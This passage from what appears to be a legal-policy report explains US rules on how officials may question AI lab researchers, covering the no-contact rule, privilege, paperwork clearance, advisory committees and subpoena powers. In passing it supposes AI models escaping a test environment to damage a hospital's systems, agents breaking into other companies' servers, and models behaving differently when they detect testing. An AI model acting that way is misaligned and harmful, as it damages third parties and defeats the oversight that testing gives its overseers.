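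Courts have not read this so generously that a government lawyer could question nearly anyone at a lab until her agency filed a case. The Department of Justice guide found that courts had generally approved covert contact before an indictment, such as sending an informant to talk to a suspect, while only a few had approved open contact. A lawyer who phones a researcher, gives her name and asks for an interview is making open contact, so she has less precedent to rely on. Gillers still describes contact before charges as the hard question, even though the 1998 law settled that the state rules apply.

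*Talao* shows how a court may handle it. Several employees of a small construction company in San Francisco complained that it had underpaid them and lied to the government about their wages. The company's lawyer opened settlement talks with the government. Prosecutors then called the bookkeeper, Lita Ferrer, before a grand jury. The day before her testimony, Ferrer went to the federal building on her own and said she would feel pressured to lie if the company's lawyer was present. The next day she met the prosecutor, Robin Harris, in a hallway, said the lawyer did not represent her, and agreed to an interview. Harris told Ferrer she had a right to a lawyer, but Ferrer didn't want one. During the interview the company's lawyer knocked on the door and demanded to speak to Ferrer, who refused. Harris wasn't sure whether to go on, so she asked her superiors, and the head of the criminal division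 told her to continue without the lawyer.

The trial judge found that Harris had violated California's rule. The appeals court agreed that the rule applied even though there was no indictment yet, because the two sides were already adversaries and the prosecutors knew that the company had a lawyer. But it held that Harris had done nothing wrong. Ferrer had approached the government to report that company officers were trying to make her commit perjury, and the court thought that using the rule to protect those officers would defeat its purpose.

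Politz also warned that officials may not approach an employee first just because the employee's interests might differ from the company's, and that courts should be sceptical of employees who accuse company lawyers of misconduct, because some hope to avoid prosecution. The decision would help a researcher whose managers told her to lie about a safety test, but it is much less clear that it would help one who only thought the test was too easy.

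*Talao* also gives companies a reason to bring in lawyers early. WilmerHale's *It's Time for a Bright Line Test for the No Contact Rule* (2016) argues that the decision's emphasis on adversarial roles encourages defence lawyers to identify themselves to prosecutors and ask that all communication go through them, and may even encourage them to start plea negotiations too soon. A lab that expects an investigation could have its lawyers send that request within a day.

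A court won't necessarily exclude evidence that the government obtained by breaching the rule. Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Prosecutors' Use of Undercover Informant Armed With False Subpoena* summarises a later decision by the same appeals court about an undercover informant. The court found no breach, but added that it would not have excluded the evidence even if there had been one, because the threat of professional discipline was enough of a deterrent. The lawyer therefore bears most of the risk. If she isn't sure whether a call is permitted, she may decide not to risk her licence for an interview, and the agency loses information that the law might have allowed it to get.

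The ABA's comment lets a lawyer seek a court order if she is uncertain whether the contact is allowed, or in exceptional circumstances if it is necessary to avoid "reasonably certain injury". A model that was still attacking other companies' servers might qualify as an exceptional circumstance, but a vague worry about what the next model could do almost certainly wouldn't.

### Engineers and inspectors

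The no-contact rule does not bind a CAISI scientist or safety inspector who isn't a lawyer. The ABA's comment allows the parties to a matter to talk to each other directly, even if both have lawyers. Under this rule, a government scientist who decides on his own to ask a lab engineer how a test worked doesn't need to consult anyone's lawyers first.

This changes if a lawyer sends the scientist. A lawyer may not use someone else to make a contact that she couldn't make herself, and California's comment on the rule specifically mentions investigators. If an agency lawyer writes the questions, picks the engineer and tells the scientist to call, she has probably broken the rule unless an exception applies. The scientist hasn't broken it, because the ethics rules don't apply to him.

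Many situations fall between these cases. For example, the scientist might write his own questions and ask the agency's lawyer whether he may put them to the engineer. The lawyer can normally answer him, because the ABA's comment lets a lawyer advise a client about a communication the client is legally entitled to make. D.C. adds the condition that the client's communication must not be made solely to avoid the rule. The lawyer's advice can turn into direction fairly easily, for instance if she starts to rewrite the questions with a lawsuit in mind.

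It would therefore make sense for an agency to have its technical staff start technical inquiries and to record that they did. This is harder once the agency is preparing a case, because its lawyers will want to control what everyone asks. The approach would help a testing body like CAISI more than an enforcement agency, whose investigators usually work closely with lawyers from the start.

### What company lawyers may do

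A lab's lawyers can also try to discourage conversations that the rule allows. The American Bar Association's *Rule 3.4(f)* (2022) generally forbids lawyers to ask witnesses not to volunteer information to the other side. It makes an exception for a client's employees and other agents, but only if the lawyer reasonably believes that staying silent won't harm the person's interests. A company lawyer could hardly believe that if an agency suspected a researcher of faking a safety test and she had evidence that she hadn't.

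Paragraph (f) covers requests to employees, not orders, though a researcher who gets an email from the legal department may not notice the difference. It does not permit a lawyer to tell anyone to lie or to ignore a subpoena. California has no equivalent paragraph, but its Rule 3.4, in the State Bar of California's *Chapter 3. Advocate*, bars lawyers from unlawfully obstructing another party's access to a witness. It is unclear whether a polite request to say nothing counts as obstruction under that rule. Nationwide, a request must leave staff free to report possible securities violations to the SEC.

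Company lawyers may also attend interviews. If an interview is voluntary, the company can refuse to allow it during work hours unless its lawyer attends. The lawyer can correct misunderstandings and stop the researcher from accidentally disclosing privileged information. Some researchers would say less with a lawyer present, presumably because the lawyer would hear everything they said about their managers.

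A company's lawyers sometimes offer to represent the researcher as well. If she accepts, the no-contact rule protects her as a client, whatever her rank. An offer alone does not give her this protection. In *Doe*, the college district had offered the second employee a lawyer, but the California Court of Appeal (2019) found no evidence that she had accepted by the time of the contact. Joint representation is also risky for the researcher. If her interests and the company's diverge, the lawyer may have to withdraw, and by then he will probably have told the company what she said.

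Finally, the lawyers can claim privilege. The Supreme Court set out how privilege applies to companies in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Upjohn, a drug manufacturer, had discovered that a foreign subsidiary had made questionable payments to government officials. Its lawyers sent a questionnaire to all its foreign managers and interviewed them and other employees. The tax authorities later demanded the questionnaires and the interview notes, and Upjohn refused.

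A lower court had limited the privilege to the senior people who act on legal advice. The Supreme Court rejected that limit, reasoning that middle-level and even junior employees can get a company into legal trouble and often have the information its lawyers need. So what a junior researcher tells the company's lawyers after an incident is privileged if the lawyers are gathering facts for legal advice, even if the no-contact rule doesn't cover her. The lawyers' notes of the conversation get strong protection too.

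But *Upjohn* protects communications, not the underlying facts. An official may ask the researcher what happened in the test, though not what she told the company's lawyer about it. An existing training log also does not become privileged when someone emails it to a lawyer.

Researchers may not find this distinction obvious, partly because of how company lawyers introduce their interviews. In a sample script from Matthews and Rossi, in *Materials for PLR Presentation*, the lawyer explains that he represents the company, that only the company can waive the privilege, and that the employee "should not discuss our conversation with others". This is accurate, but a researcher who hears it just after an incident could easily conclude that she may not discuss the incident at all. To avoid this confusion, the lawyer could add a sentence saying that the researcher remains free to tell officials the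 facts.

A lab can also ask its lawyers to run the whole incident review, and privilege may then cover the most complete written account of what went wrong. Officials would have the logs but not the analysis, so they would need to talk to the people who understand the logs.

### Exceptions for employees who call first

Two financial regulators have written exceptions that specify when their staff can bypass a company's lawyers. The first is the SEC's Rule 21F-17(b), in the eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*. If an employee, director, officer or agent of a company that has a lawyer contacts the SEC about a possible securities law violation, SEC staff may discuss it with that person directly, without the lawyer's consent.

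The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, has a nearly identical rule. Section 165.18 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Staff communications with whistleblowers from represented entities*, allows CFTC staff to directly contact a whistleblower who has approached the agency about a potential violation of the Commodity Exchange Act. Staff may discuss "the subject of the whistleblower's communication", so the conversation must relate to what she came to report.

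Both agencies adopted their rules in 2011. Their lawyers don't have to argue about whether the parties are already adversaries or whether an employee's acts may be imputed to the company. Under these exceptions, whether the lawyer may talk depends on who made the first contact, which usually makes no difference under the ordinary no-contact rule. The exceptions are much narrower than the blanket freedom the Justice Department once claimed, which may be one reason they have lasted.

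An AI version could be just as short. It would name an agency, describe which risks or violations an employee may report, and authorise the agency's staff to reply without the consent of the company's lawyers. The agency would need legal authority to make such a rule, which CAISI probably lacks. Copying the SEC's text would not cover the regular interviews that Wasil and colleagues proposed, because the SEC's rule applies only when the employee makes contact first, and in those interviews officials would do so. Congress could drop that condition, but companies would object, with some justification, that the government could then question their staff during a lawsuit without telling their lawyers.

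### Questioning a researcher after an incident

Suppose a lab's model gets out of a test environment and damages a hospital's computers. A week earlier, one of the lab's researchers had run a safety test that the model passed. The government wants to know what she tested and whether anything about the result seemed odd.

The no-contact rule doesn't apply if a CAISI scientist contacts an AI company employee on his own initiative. He doesn't need a lawyer's permission to ask her questions, though she and her employer can both refuse, and her confidentiality agreement may prevent her from answering. If an agency lawyer gives him the questions and tells him to call, the rule applies as if the lawyer had made the call.

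Suppose the government lawyer calls an employee on the first morning, before the lab has hired anyone to deal with the incident. She may well be free to do so, because having an in-house legal department doesn't prove that the lab has a lawyer for this matter. That afternoon, a law firm writes to say that it represents the company in everything connected with the hospital. From then on, she needs the firm's consent to talk to covered employees, unless the law treats her call as an authorised investigative contact. That argument is much weaker once her agency has sued the lab.

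The answer also depends on whom she wants to question. Assuming that the law firm has written and no exception applies, the three versions of the rule work out roughly like this:

| Person the government lawyer wants to question | Consent needed under the ABA text? | In California? | In D.C.? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of safety, who is advising the law firm | Yes | Probably, as a managing agent | Only if she can make binding decisions about the case |
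| Researcher who ran the test | Yes, if the company could be liable for how she ran it | Yes, if the questions concern her own conduct and the company could be liable for it | No, but the lawyer must disclose her role if the company is an adverse party |
| Colleague who only watched | Probably not | Probably not | No, with the same disclosure |
| Researcher who has since left | No | No | No |

In California, whether a lawyer must ask the company's lawyers first could depend heavily on how the questions are worded. "Did you skip any steps?" is about the researcher's own acts, while "What did the model do after it reached the hospital?" may not be. A lawyer could try to ask only the second kind of question, but it would be hard to interview a researcher about a safety test without discussing how the researcher ran it.

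If the researcher calls first, whether government lawyers can talk to her without asking the company's lawyers depends on whom she calls and why. If she tells the SEC that the lab misled investors about the test, Rule 21F-17(b) allows the SEC's lawyers to talk to her. If she tells a federal prosecutor in California that her manager has ordered her to lie to a grand jury, *Talao* supports continuing the conversation. If she tells a Federal Trade Commission lawyer that the test was too easy, neither exception clearly applies, and the lawyer may have to end the call.

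The researcher can avoid this requirement by hiring her own lawyer. Under both the ABA text and California's version, that lawyer's consent is enough, even if the company's lawyers object. The company's lawyers can still remind her of her confidentiality agreement, and she will have to pay her own lawyer unless someone else does.

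## Rules that bind agencies when they ask questions

Suppose a CAISI scientist and a lab engineer both want to talk, the lab doesn't object, and no government lawyer is involved, so the no-contact rule doesn't apply. Federal law still regulates how the scientist's agency may ask its questions and what it may do with the answers. Congress wrote most of these rules decades ago, with tax forms and industry advisory panels in mind. None of them bars an official from talking to an engineer, but they can require a public notice or add months of delay, and an agency lawyer who isn't sure whether they apply may advise against the conversation.

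### Ten people and the same questions

The Paperwork Reduction Act is the rule most likely to apply to a programme of interviews. A federal agency needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, before it asks ten or more "persons" outside the federal government identical questions within twelve months, even if answering is voluntary. The regulation under the Act, eCFR's *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (1995), also covers interview guides, oral communications and telephone requests. OMB's *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (1995), the notice that introduced the regulation, quotes congressional committees that wanted to cover questions in written, oral, electronic or any other form.

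Who counts as a person is less obvious. Employees who answer as part of their job don't count separately from their employer, so twenty engineers who answer on behalf of one lab count as one person. Engineers who speak for themselves, without the company's involvement, probably count individually. An agency that goes through the companies can therefore question far more people than one with direct access before it reaches ten persons.

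There are only a handful of frontier labs, but the regulation presumes that a request to "all or a substantial majority of an industry" reaches ten or more respondents, so treating each lab as one respondent might not keep an agency under ten. *Do I need clearance?*, part of a federal guide to the Act, tells agencies in this position only that they "may need" approval. Whether the presumption applies depends largely on how the agency defines the industry. Five labs could be nearly all the developers of frontier models but a tiny share of the companies that develop AI. The agency could also try to rebut the presumption, though it would be safer to ask OMB first.

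Approval is slow. The agency drafts its questions, publishes a notice and takes public comments for 60 days, then publishes a second notice for another 30 days while OMB reviews the request. *PRA approval process*, from the same guide, reports that most agencies estimate six to nine months for the whole process. 18F, a government digital-services team that has since closed, estimated nine to twelve months. A lab may release several models in that time. Labs can also learn from the notices roughly what officials want to know before anyone asks an engineer. A faster emergency procedure might suit questions about an attack still under way, but not routine interviews.

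OMB won't approve a collection that requires people to report more often than quarterly unless the agency shows a substantial need. Wasil and colleagues suggested interviews perhaps every month, so an agency that made them compulsory would have to show such a need. OMB also objects to promises of confidentiality that no statute or regulation supports. In any interview programme, an engineer will probably want to know whether her name will stay secret, and the official may not have the authority to promise that it will.

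Several kinds of questions are exempt:

- A request for facts or opinions addressed to a single person. An official can write to one engineer about one odd test result, though a hundred identical letters to a hundred engineers would not qualify.
- Questions at or in connection with a public meeting, which is little use for secrets.
- What an official sees for himself, and unscripted conversation connected with it. A government scientist who watches a safety test can ask the people who run it what just happened.
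- Unscripted follow-up questions that clarify answers to a questionnaire OMB has already approved.

The Act exempts criminal investigations, civil and administrative investigations of specific people or companies, and intelligence activities, according to the United States Code's *Rules and regulations*. For civil and administrative investigations, the regulation also requires the agency to have first opened a case file or its equivalent on a particular party. The Act still covers inquiries into an entire industry, apart from some antitrust work. An agency can therefore, without approval, put the same questions to every researcher at one lab it is investigating, but it needs approval to survey researchers across the industry.

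An agency that asks voluntary questions without the required approval faces only a mild penalty. The Act mainly protects people from punishment for ignoring an unapproved request, and an engineer can't be punished for declining a voluntary interview even without that protection. A lab that objects to the questions can ask OMB to decide whether anyone has to answer them, and OMB must normally respond within 60 days. Agencies probably comply mostly because their lawyers tell them not to start without approval.

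### When a meeting becomes a committee

An official who wants to hear from several engineers at once has to consider the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. Advisory committees, which may also be called task forces, panels or working groups, let the government get recommendations from outside experts and affected parties (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024, *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*). A committee under the Act generally needs a charter, a balanced membership and advance notice of its meetings. Unless an exception applies, the meetings must also be open to the public, which would make it very difficult for an engineer to describe an unreleased model.

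According to official guidance reproduced by FindLaw, the Act covers a group only if the executive branch has "established" or "utilized" it. The group must also give advice as a group. The 2017 Code of Federal Regulations exempted meetings at which officials seek advice from people individually and "not from the group as a whole". The current version, in the eCFR, keeps that exemption and another for groups that meet to exchange facts or information.

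Joint advice is subject to special rules because a committee's recommendation can carry more weight than the separate opinions of its members. If industry engineers agree on a safety threshold in private, an agency may adopt it as expert opinion, and outsiders have no chance to point out that all the engineers work for companies the threshold would affect. This is much less likely when each engineer describes a different problem. In a 1993 case about Hillary Clinton's health care task force, the federal appeals court in Washington added that a committee should largely have an organised structure, a fixed membership and a specific purpose. A one-off meeting usually lacks at least the first two.

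If CAISI invites ten safety researchers to a secure room and asks each of them whether models behave differently when they detect a test, that is almost certainly fine. If the same ten meet every quarter and CAISI asks them to recommend how much evidence should delay a release, it has probably created an advisory committee. In cases between these two, officials can reduce the risk of creating one by not asking for a vote or a joint statement. They can also let an industry body organise the meeting, since the Act doesn't cover groups that outsiders create and that the executive branch doesn't actually manage or control.

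The Director of National Intelligence can also exempt an advisory committee that his office uses, if he determines that national security prevents it from complying. This could matter for the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump placed under the Director in October 2026, because an exemption could let the Force use a standing panel of lab researchers without the charter and public notices that the same panel might need at the Commerce Department.

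### Private talks while a case or rule is pending

Officials who decide cases or write rules face limits on private ("ex parte") contact, meaning contact off the public record and without notice to the other parties. The strictest limits are in section 557(d) of title 5 of the U.S. Code. In a formal proceeding, where the agency must decide on the basis of a hearing record, interested outsiders and officials who are likely to take part in the decision may not privately discuss the merits with each other. If they do, the official must put the communication, or a memo of what was said, on the public record.

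For example, if the Federal Trade Commission brought a formal case against a lab over false safety claims, neither the administrative judge nor the commissioners who might hear an appeal could phone one of the lab's engineers to ask how a test worked. The investigators could still talk to the engineer, subject to the no-contact rule, because they don't decide the case.

Agencies write most regulations through a less formal process, in which they publish a proposal, take comments and issue a final rule. Section 557(d) doesn't apply to this process, but the appeals court in Washington imposed a similar restriction in *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977). The Federal Communications Commission had restricted which films and sports events pay-cable channels could show, and lobbyists from the broadcasting and cable industries had met commissioners privately before the final decision. The court worried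 that there was one record for the public and another for insiders. It held that once an agency has proposed a rule, officials involved in the decision should refuse to discuss it privately with interested parties, and should put any such contacts that occur in the public file.

The same court retreated from this position in *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981). Environmentalists had objected to private meetings about pollution limits for coal-fired power plants, including some held after the comment period closed. The court declined to ban such meetings, reasoning that unelected officials who make general policy should be accessible to the people it affects. But where the statute requires a complete record, the agency must put information of central relevance in the docket. *Costle* is now the better guide to ordinary rulemaking. Many agencies still write a memo after each meeting because of *Home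 Box Office*, and some have their own rules that require one.

A memo in a public docket could reveal confidential information if it discusses an unreleased model. The agency can publish a general summary and withhold the secret parts. But if its final rule relies heavily on what an engineer said, other companies can fairly complain that they had no chance to respond to it.

These limits barely affect CAISI in its present role. Rob Reich, a political scientist who worked at the AI Safety Institute until January 2025, said that it informed policymakers but did not make law, policy or regulation itself (Reich (2025), in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*). If Congress gave CAISI the power to license models, its scientists would have to be much more careful about whom they spoke to while an application was pending.

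### Keeping the company's secrets

An official may listen to a trade secret, but the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority. An employee who is convicted can be imprisoned for up to a year and loses his job. The Act covers trade secrets, processes and operations, among other things, so it would protect most of what an engineer could say about how her lab trains a model.

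Labs tend to worry more about the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request an agency's records. An official's notes of an interview are usually agency records, even if nobody recorded the conversation. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court made this easier in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), which ended the requirement to prove that release would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

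The exemption should therefore cover an unreleased model's architecture. It may not cover an engineer's remark that her managers ignored a warning, because a judge could find the remark embarrassing rather than commercial and order its release. Under a 1987 executive order, agencies generally have to tell a company before they release information that it submitted and marked as confidential, so that the company can object or sue.

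This procedure works well when the lab arranges the interview. If an engineer talks to an official privately, a notice to the company could reveal that someone had talked. The agency might withhold her name under a separate exemption for personal privacy, but her employer could often guess who she was from the details. The exemption that most directly protects confidential sources covers only law-enforcement records, and CAISI doesn't enforce any law. An honest official would tell her at the start that he can protect the company's secrets fairly well but her identity less reliably.

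### Pressure and the First Amendment

Government lawyers may also worry that informal contact with a company could count as unconstitutional pressure. The main precedent is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). After the 2018 Parkland school shooting, Maria Vullo, New York's insurance regulator, allegedly told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would overlook some of its violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups, especially the National Rifle Association. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the association could sue. Officials may criticise a speaker and try to persuade others to agree, but they may not threaten a third party with government action to punish or suppress the speaker's views.

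*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a few weeks later, concerned Biden administration officials who had asked social media companies to remove posts on Covid and elections. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued. On July 4, 2023, a federal judge in Louisiana barred many agencies and officials from, among other things, meeting the companies to urge them to remove protected speech. His order made exceptions for crime and national security threats. Even so, the State Department cancelled a regular meeting with Facebook the next day, the Washington Post reported.

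An appeals court then narrowed the injunction, mostly to a ban on coercing or significantly encouraging companies to remove protected posts. The Supreme Court suspended the injunction in October 2023 and reversed the appeals court in June 2024, by six votes to three. It found that none of the plaintiffs had standing, because they hadn't shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own moderation policies, were likely to cause them future harm. The ruling ended the injunction, but the Court did not decide where persuasion becomes coercion.

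Neither case prevents an ordinary fact-finding interview. A claim like the NRA's requires both a threat and an attempt to punish or suppress someone's speech. An official who asks an engineer what a model did in testing wants the engineer to say more, and an official who accepts a refusal hasn't threatened anyone. The Louisiana injunction, even at its broadest, wouldn't have covered such a conversation because it dealt with requests to take down speech.

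The risk is greater when an official uses the meeting to pressure the lab, for example by suggesting that it stop a researcher from publishing her worries and mentioning that its federal contract is up for renewal. That would look a lot like *Vullo*, with the researcher in the NRA's place. After *Murthy*, she would still have to show that she couldn't publish because of the official's remark and not the lab's own wishes. Pressure to change how a model answers political questions might raise a similar problem, although courts have only begun to consider whose speech a model's output is, if anyone's.

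An official could also threaten a lab to make it answer. That is closer to compelled speech than to censorship, and the government often lawfully compels people to provide facts. The better objection is usually that the official's agency has no power to demand an answer but pretends it does.

Courts judge a threat in context, and recent events make it harder for officials to keep a conversation relaxed. Gold reported for CNN in August 2026, in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, that the Defense Secretary had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk because it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A federal court had just ruled against the designation, though a related case was pending. A company with that experience might take a polite request as a threat. The official can reduce this risk by saying in writing that the interview is voluntary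 and that refusing will have no consequences, provided this is true.

### One questionnaire for a hundred researchers

Suppose CAISI wants to ask twenty researchers at each of five labs the same fifteen questions about how models behave when they detect that they are being tested.

If CAISI put the same questions to a hundred researchers at five labs, it would almost certainly need OMB's approval, which the Paperwork Reduction Act generally requires when an agency questions ten or more people. If the researchers speak for themselves, there are a hundred respondents. If they answer as employees, there are only five, but those five labs could well be a substantial majority of the industry, in which case the Act's regulations presume that there are at least ten. CAISI should expect to wait at least six months for approval.

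The other rules matter less. The researchers answer separately, so they don't form an advisory committee. CAISI isn't deciding a case or writing a regulation, so the limits on private contact don't apply. The interviews raise no First Amendment problem if nobody makes threats. CAISI does have a duty to protect trade secrets, so it would need secure storage and an honest statement about confidentiality before the first interview.

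CAISI could change the design in several ways:

| Design | OMB approval? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions for twenty researchers at each of five labs | Yes | A wait of six months or more, with public notice |
| Same questions at two labs, with staff answering for their employers | Probably not | Nothing from the other three labs, and answers the companies may have shaped |
| Same questions for nine researchers who speak for themselves | Probably not | A tiny sample |
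| A different, unscripted conversation with each researcher | Probably not | Answers that are hard to compare |
| Same questions at one lab, after an enforcement agency opens a case file on it | No | The lab will call its lawyers |
| An approved core questionnaire with unscripted follow-ups | Yes, renewed at least every three years | The first wait |

The unscripted conversations are the quickest way to start. 18F listed unstructured interviews among the methods that don't need approval, but warned that asking ten or more people identical, structured questions normally does, so the conversations must differ. The semi-structured interviews that Wasil and colleagues favour would still need approval if every researcher is asked the same prepared questions, even if the interviewer is free to follow up. An interviewer could instead read about each researcher's work and write new questions each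 time. This might produce better interviews, but it is a lot of work for an agency that, according to Gold, has a staff of roughly thirty.

CAISI can't use the enforcement option. Even an agency with enforcement powers, such as the Federal Trade Commission, couldn't safely open five case files just to run the same survey at five labs, because the exemption doesn't cover inquiries into a whole industry.

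CAISI's best plan is probably to apply now for approval of a short core questionnaire and hold unscripted conversations while it waits. Approval can last up to three years, and follow-up questions need no separate clearance if they clarify the answers. The core questions would have to be general enough to stay useful for that long, because any substantive change needs OMB's approval again. For example, "Has a model behaved differently when it detected a test?" will probably still be worth asking in 2029, unlike a question about a particular model.

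### What the White House told CAISI

By 2026 CAISI may have had more pressing problems than the Paperwork Reduction Act. On May 5 the centre announced its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, but a few days later it deleted the announcement at the White House's request. Gold's sources said the White House thought the announcement would conflict with an executive order that Trump planned to sign. CAISI had also been told to step back and stop communicating with the public, and it was barred from meeting even with other agencies.

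In November the Associated Press reported that the White House's involvement had grown. Two former officials said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, and neither outlet published a written instruction. The announcement's disappearance was publicly visible, but the reason for it was not. Gold doesn't say that CAISI had to stop talking to the labs, or whether the instructions were still in force in August. An engineer at a lab with a testing agreement isn't quite "the public", but a CAISI scientist who had just heard that he couldn't meet colleagues from another agency might well ask permission before phoning her.

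These restrictions are political choices. No statute required CAISI to take down its announcement or avoid meetings, and the White House could quickly lift the instructions. It could not waive the Paperwork Reduction Act so easily, because Congress passed it. But OMB is part of the President's own office and could approve a questionnaire quickly if he wanted it to. Federal employees also have a statutory right to give information to Congress, so an instruction to stay silent in public can't lawfully stop a CAISI scientist from telling a congressional committee what he has learned, although he would still have to protect classified information.

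People disagree about whether the closer link to the White House is harmful. Critics told the Associated Press that the centre might alter or mute its findings in deference to the tech industry. Others think the link could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Reich argued in 2025 that a democracy needs some public scientific bodies with at least partial protection from partisan politics. This protection seems particularly important for a body that depends on people speaking to it candidly. An engineer may be willing to tell a government scientist that her lab's safeguards are weak, but less willing if she thinks her answer will reach officials in a dispute with her employer.

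In *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US*, Whitford (July 2026) reported that AI companies were worried about the government's lack of transparency. She expected the worry to persist because civilian and intelligence agencies did not seem to be coordinating their work. According to Gold, some in the administration want to route testing through the National Security Agency, while others object that its rules for sensitive information would complicate the work. Moving testing there could also exempt the agency's interviews with lab staff from the Paperwork Reduction Act, if they counted as intelligence activities. Officials could then ask a hundred researchers the same fifteen questions without OMB approval, though some researchers might be unwilling to talk to an intelligence agency.

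## Powers to make lab staff answer in the United States

CAISI can't make anyone answer a question, so an engineer who ignores its emails faces no penalty. Several other American bodies can demand answers. By November 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and several states had sent compulsory demands to OpenAI, Anthropic or both, mostly for documents. Making a particular engineer explain those documents is harder, and questioning her without her employer's lawyers present is harder still.

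### Constitutional limits

The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm refused to let a workplace-safety inspector into the working area without a warrant, since nobody had complained about the firm. The Supreme Court ruled that the inspector needed one, although the federal statute was written to allow inspections without it. But the Court made the warrant easy to get, because the agency needs no evidence of a violation if it picked the business under a neutral general plan.

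In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a police search of a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant because junkyards were "closely regulated". In such an industry, a statute can authorise inspections without a warrant if the government has a substantial interest, surprise visits are necessary, and the statute limits when, where and what inspectors may search.

Los Angeles similarly let police demand to see a hotel's guest register on the spot, and made it a crime for the owner to refuse. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck this down because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before complying. The Court also said it had only ever recognised four industries as closely regulated: liquor, guns, mining and junkyards.

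Frontier AI is unlikely to become the fifth such industry soon, because labs need no licence and the few laws written for them are new. An official who wants to inspect a lab's safety work on site would therefore need either the company's consent or both a warrant and a statute that authorises the inspection.

These cases protect premises and papers, not what people remember. A warrant would let an inspector into the building but wouldn't oblige anyone there to talk to him. An agency that only wants an engineer's testimony can subpoena the engineer without a warrant. Courts enforce agency subpoenas fairly readily. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand reasonably definite, and the information relevant.

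The Fifth Amendment lets a person refuse to give testimony that could incriminate her. A company has no such right, and an engineer can't refuse just because her answer would get her employer into trouble. Under *Braswell v. United States* (1988), an employee who holds company records must hand them over even if they incriminate her.

This protection could matter after an incident, such as a test in which agents broke into another company's servers. An engineer who supervised the test might fear a computer-crime charge, and a careful lawyer would probably tell her to say nothing until the risk was clearer. The government can compel her to answer by granting immunity, which prevents prosecutors from using her answers, or evidence derived from them, against her. Prosecutors tend to be reluctant to grant immunity before they know who did what.

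A confidentiality agreement or trade secret generally does not excuse a witness from answering a valid subpoena, though the witness or the company can ask for confidential treatment. An engineer who wants to talk may welcome an order to testify, because she can tell her employer she had no choice.

### Who can demand testimony

At least five powers can reach a named researcher. They work roughly like this:

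| Power | Who holds it | What triggers it | Who may attend for the witness | How to contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil investigative demand | The FTC | Reason to believe a person has information about a possible unfair or deceptive practice | Her lawyer | Petition the FTC, then argue in court if it seeks an order |
| Defense Production Act subpoena | The President, who has delegated the power to the Commerce Department | A need for information to carry out the Act | Her lawyer | Refuse and argue in court, at the risk of prosecution |
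| Congressional subpoena | House and Senate committees | A legislative purpose within the committee's remit | Her lawyer | Refuse and risk a contempt charge |
| State investigative subpoena | A state attorney general | A possible breach of state law | Usually her lawyer | Object, then argue in state court |
| Federal grand jury subpoena | Federal prosecutors | A possible federal crime | Nobody, since her lawyer waits outside | Ask a judge to quash it |

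In most of these settings, the witness's lawyer can also be the company's lawyer. Federal law gives anyone whom an agency compels to appear the right to bring a lawyer. In *SEC v. Csapo* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the SEC couldn't exclude a witness's chosen lawyer merely because he represented others in the same investigation. The agency needed concrete evidence that his presence would obstruct its work. The company's lawyer may therefore be in the room even when an agency compels testimony, and an engineer who doesn't want her managers to learn what she said will need her own lawyer.

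### The Federal Trade Commission

Section 20 of the FTC Act lets the agency send a civil investigative demand to any person who may have relevant information, even if it doesn't suspect that person of anything. If the FTC names a researcher in a demand for testimony, she has to appear. If the demand instead names the company and lists topics, FTC rules let the company choose who testifies. That representative must learn what information is reasonably available to the company, but she could be a policy director who prepared with lawyers and never saw the test she is asked about. Her answers count as the company's, which is more useful in a lawsuit than to an official who wants to know why two engineers disagreed about a result.

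If the FTC doesn't know which researchers to summon, it can first require the company to state in writing who ran a test, who read the logs and who decided to continue. This takes longer than asking for a company representative, but it prevents the company from sending someone who doesn't know what happened.

A recipient has up to 20 days to petition the FTC to withdraw or narrow a demand, and her lawyers must first try to settle the dispute with the agency's staff. If she loses and still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to order her to comply, and she risks contempt only if she disobeys that order. Both sides therefore have a reason to negotiate, and a company can use the negotiations to offer a briefing instead of making an engineer available.

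The FTC's other main power to gather information, section 6(b) of the FTC Act, suits studies of a whole industry. In January 2024 the agency used it to order Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to give details of their AI investments and partnerships within 45 days. Companies answer these orders in writing, so the agency sees only answers that their lawyers have approved.

The subject of an investigation also limits what the FTC can ask. Consumer protection clearly covers whether a lab misled customers about its safeguards, but probably not how quickly AI is speeding up the lab's own research, unless the lab has made public claims about it. The FTC can legally share compelled testimony with few bodies other than law-enforcement agencies. CAISI's scientists therefore probably couldn't read the transcripts routinely, though they may be the officials best able to understand an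 engineer's answers.

### The demands of October 2026

On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Curi's unnamed source said the agency also planned to compel top AI executives to testify.

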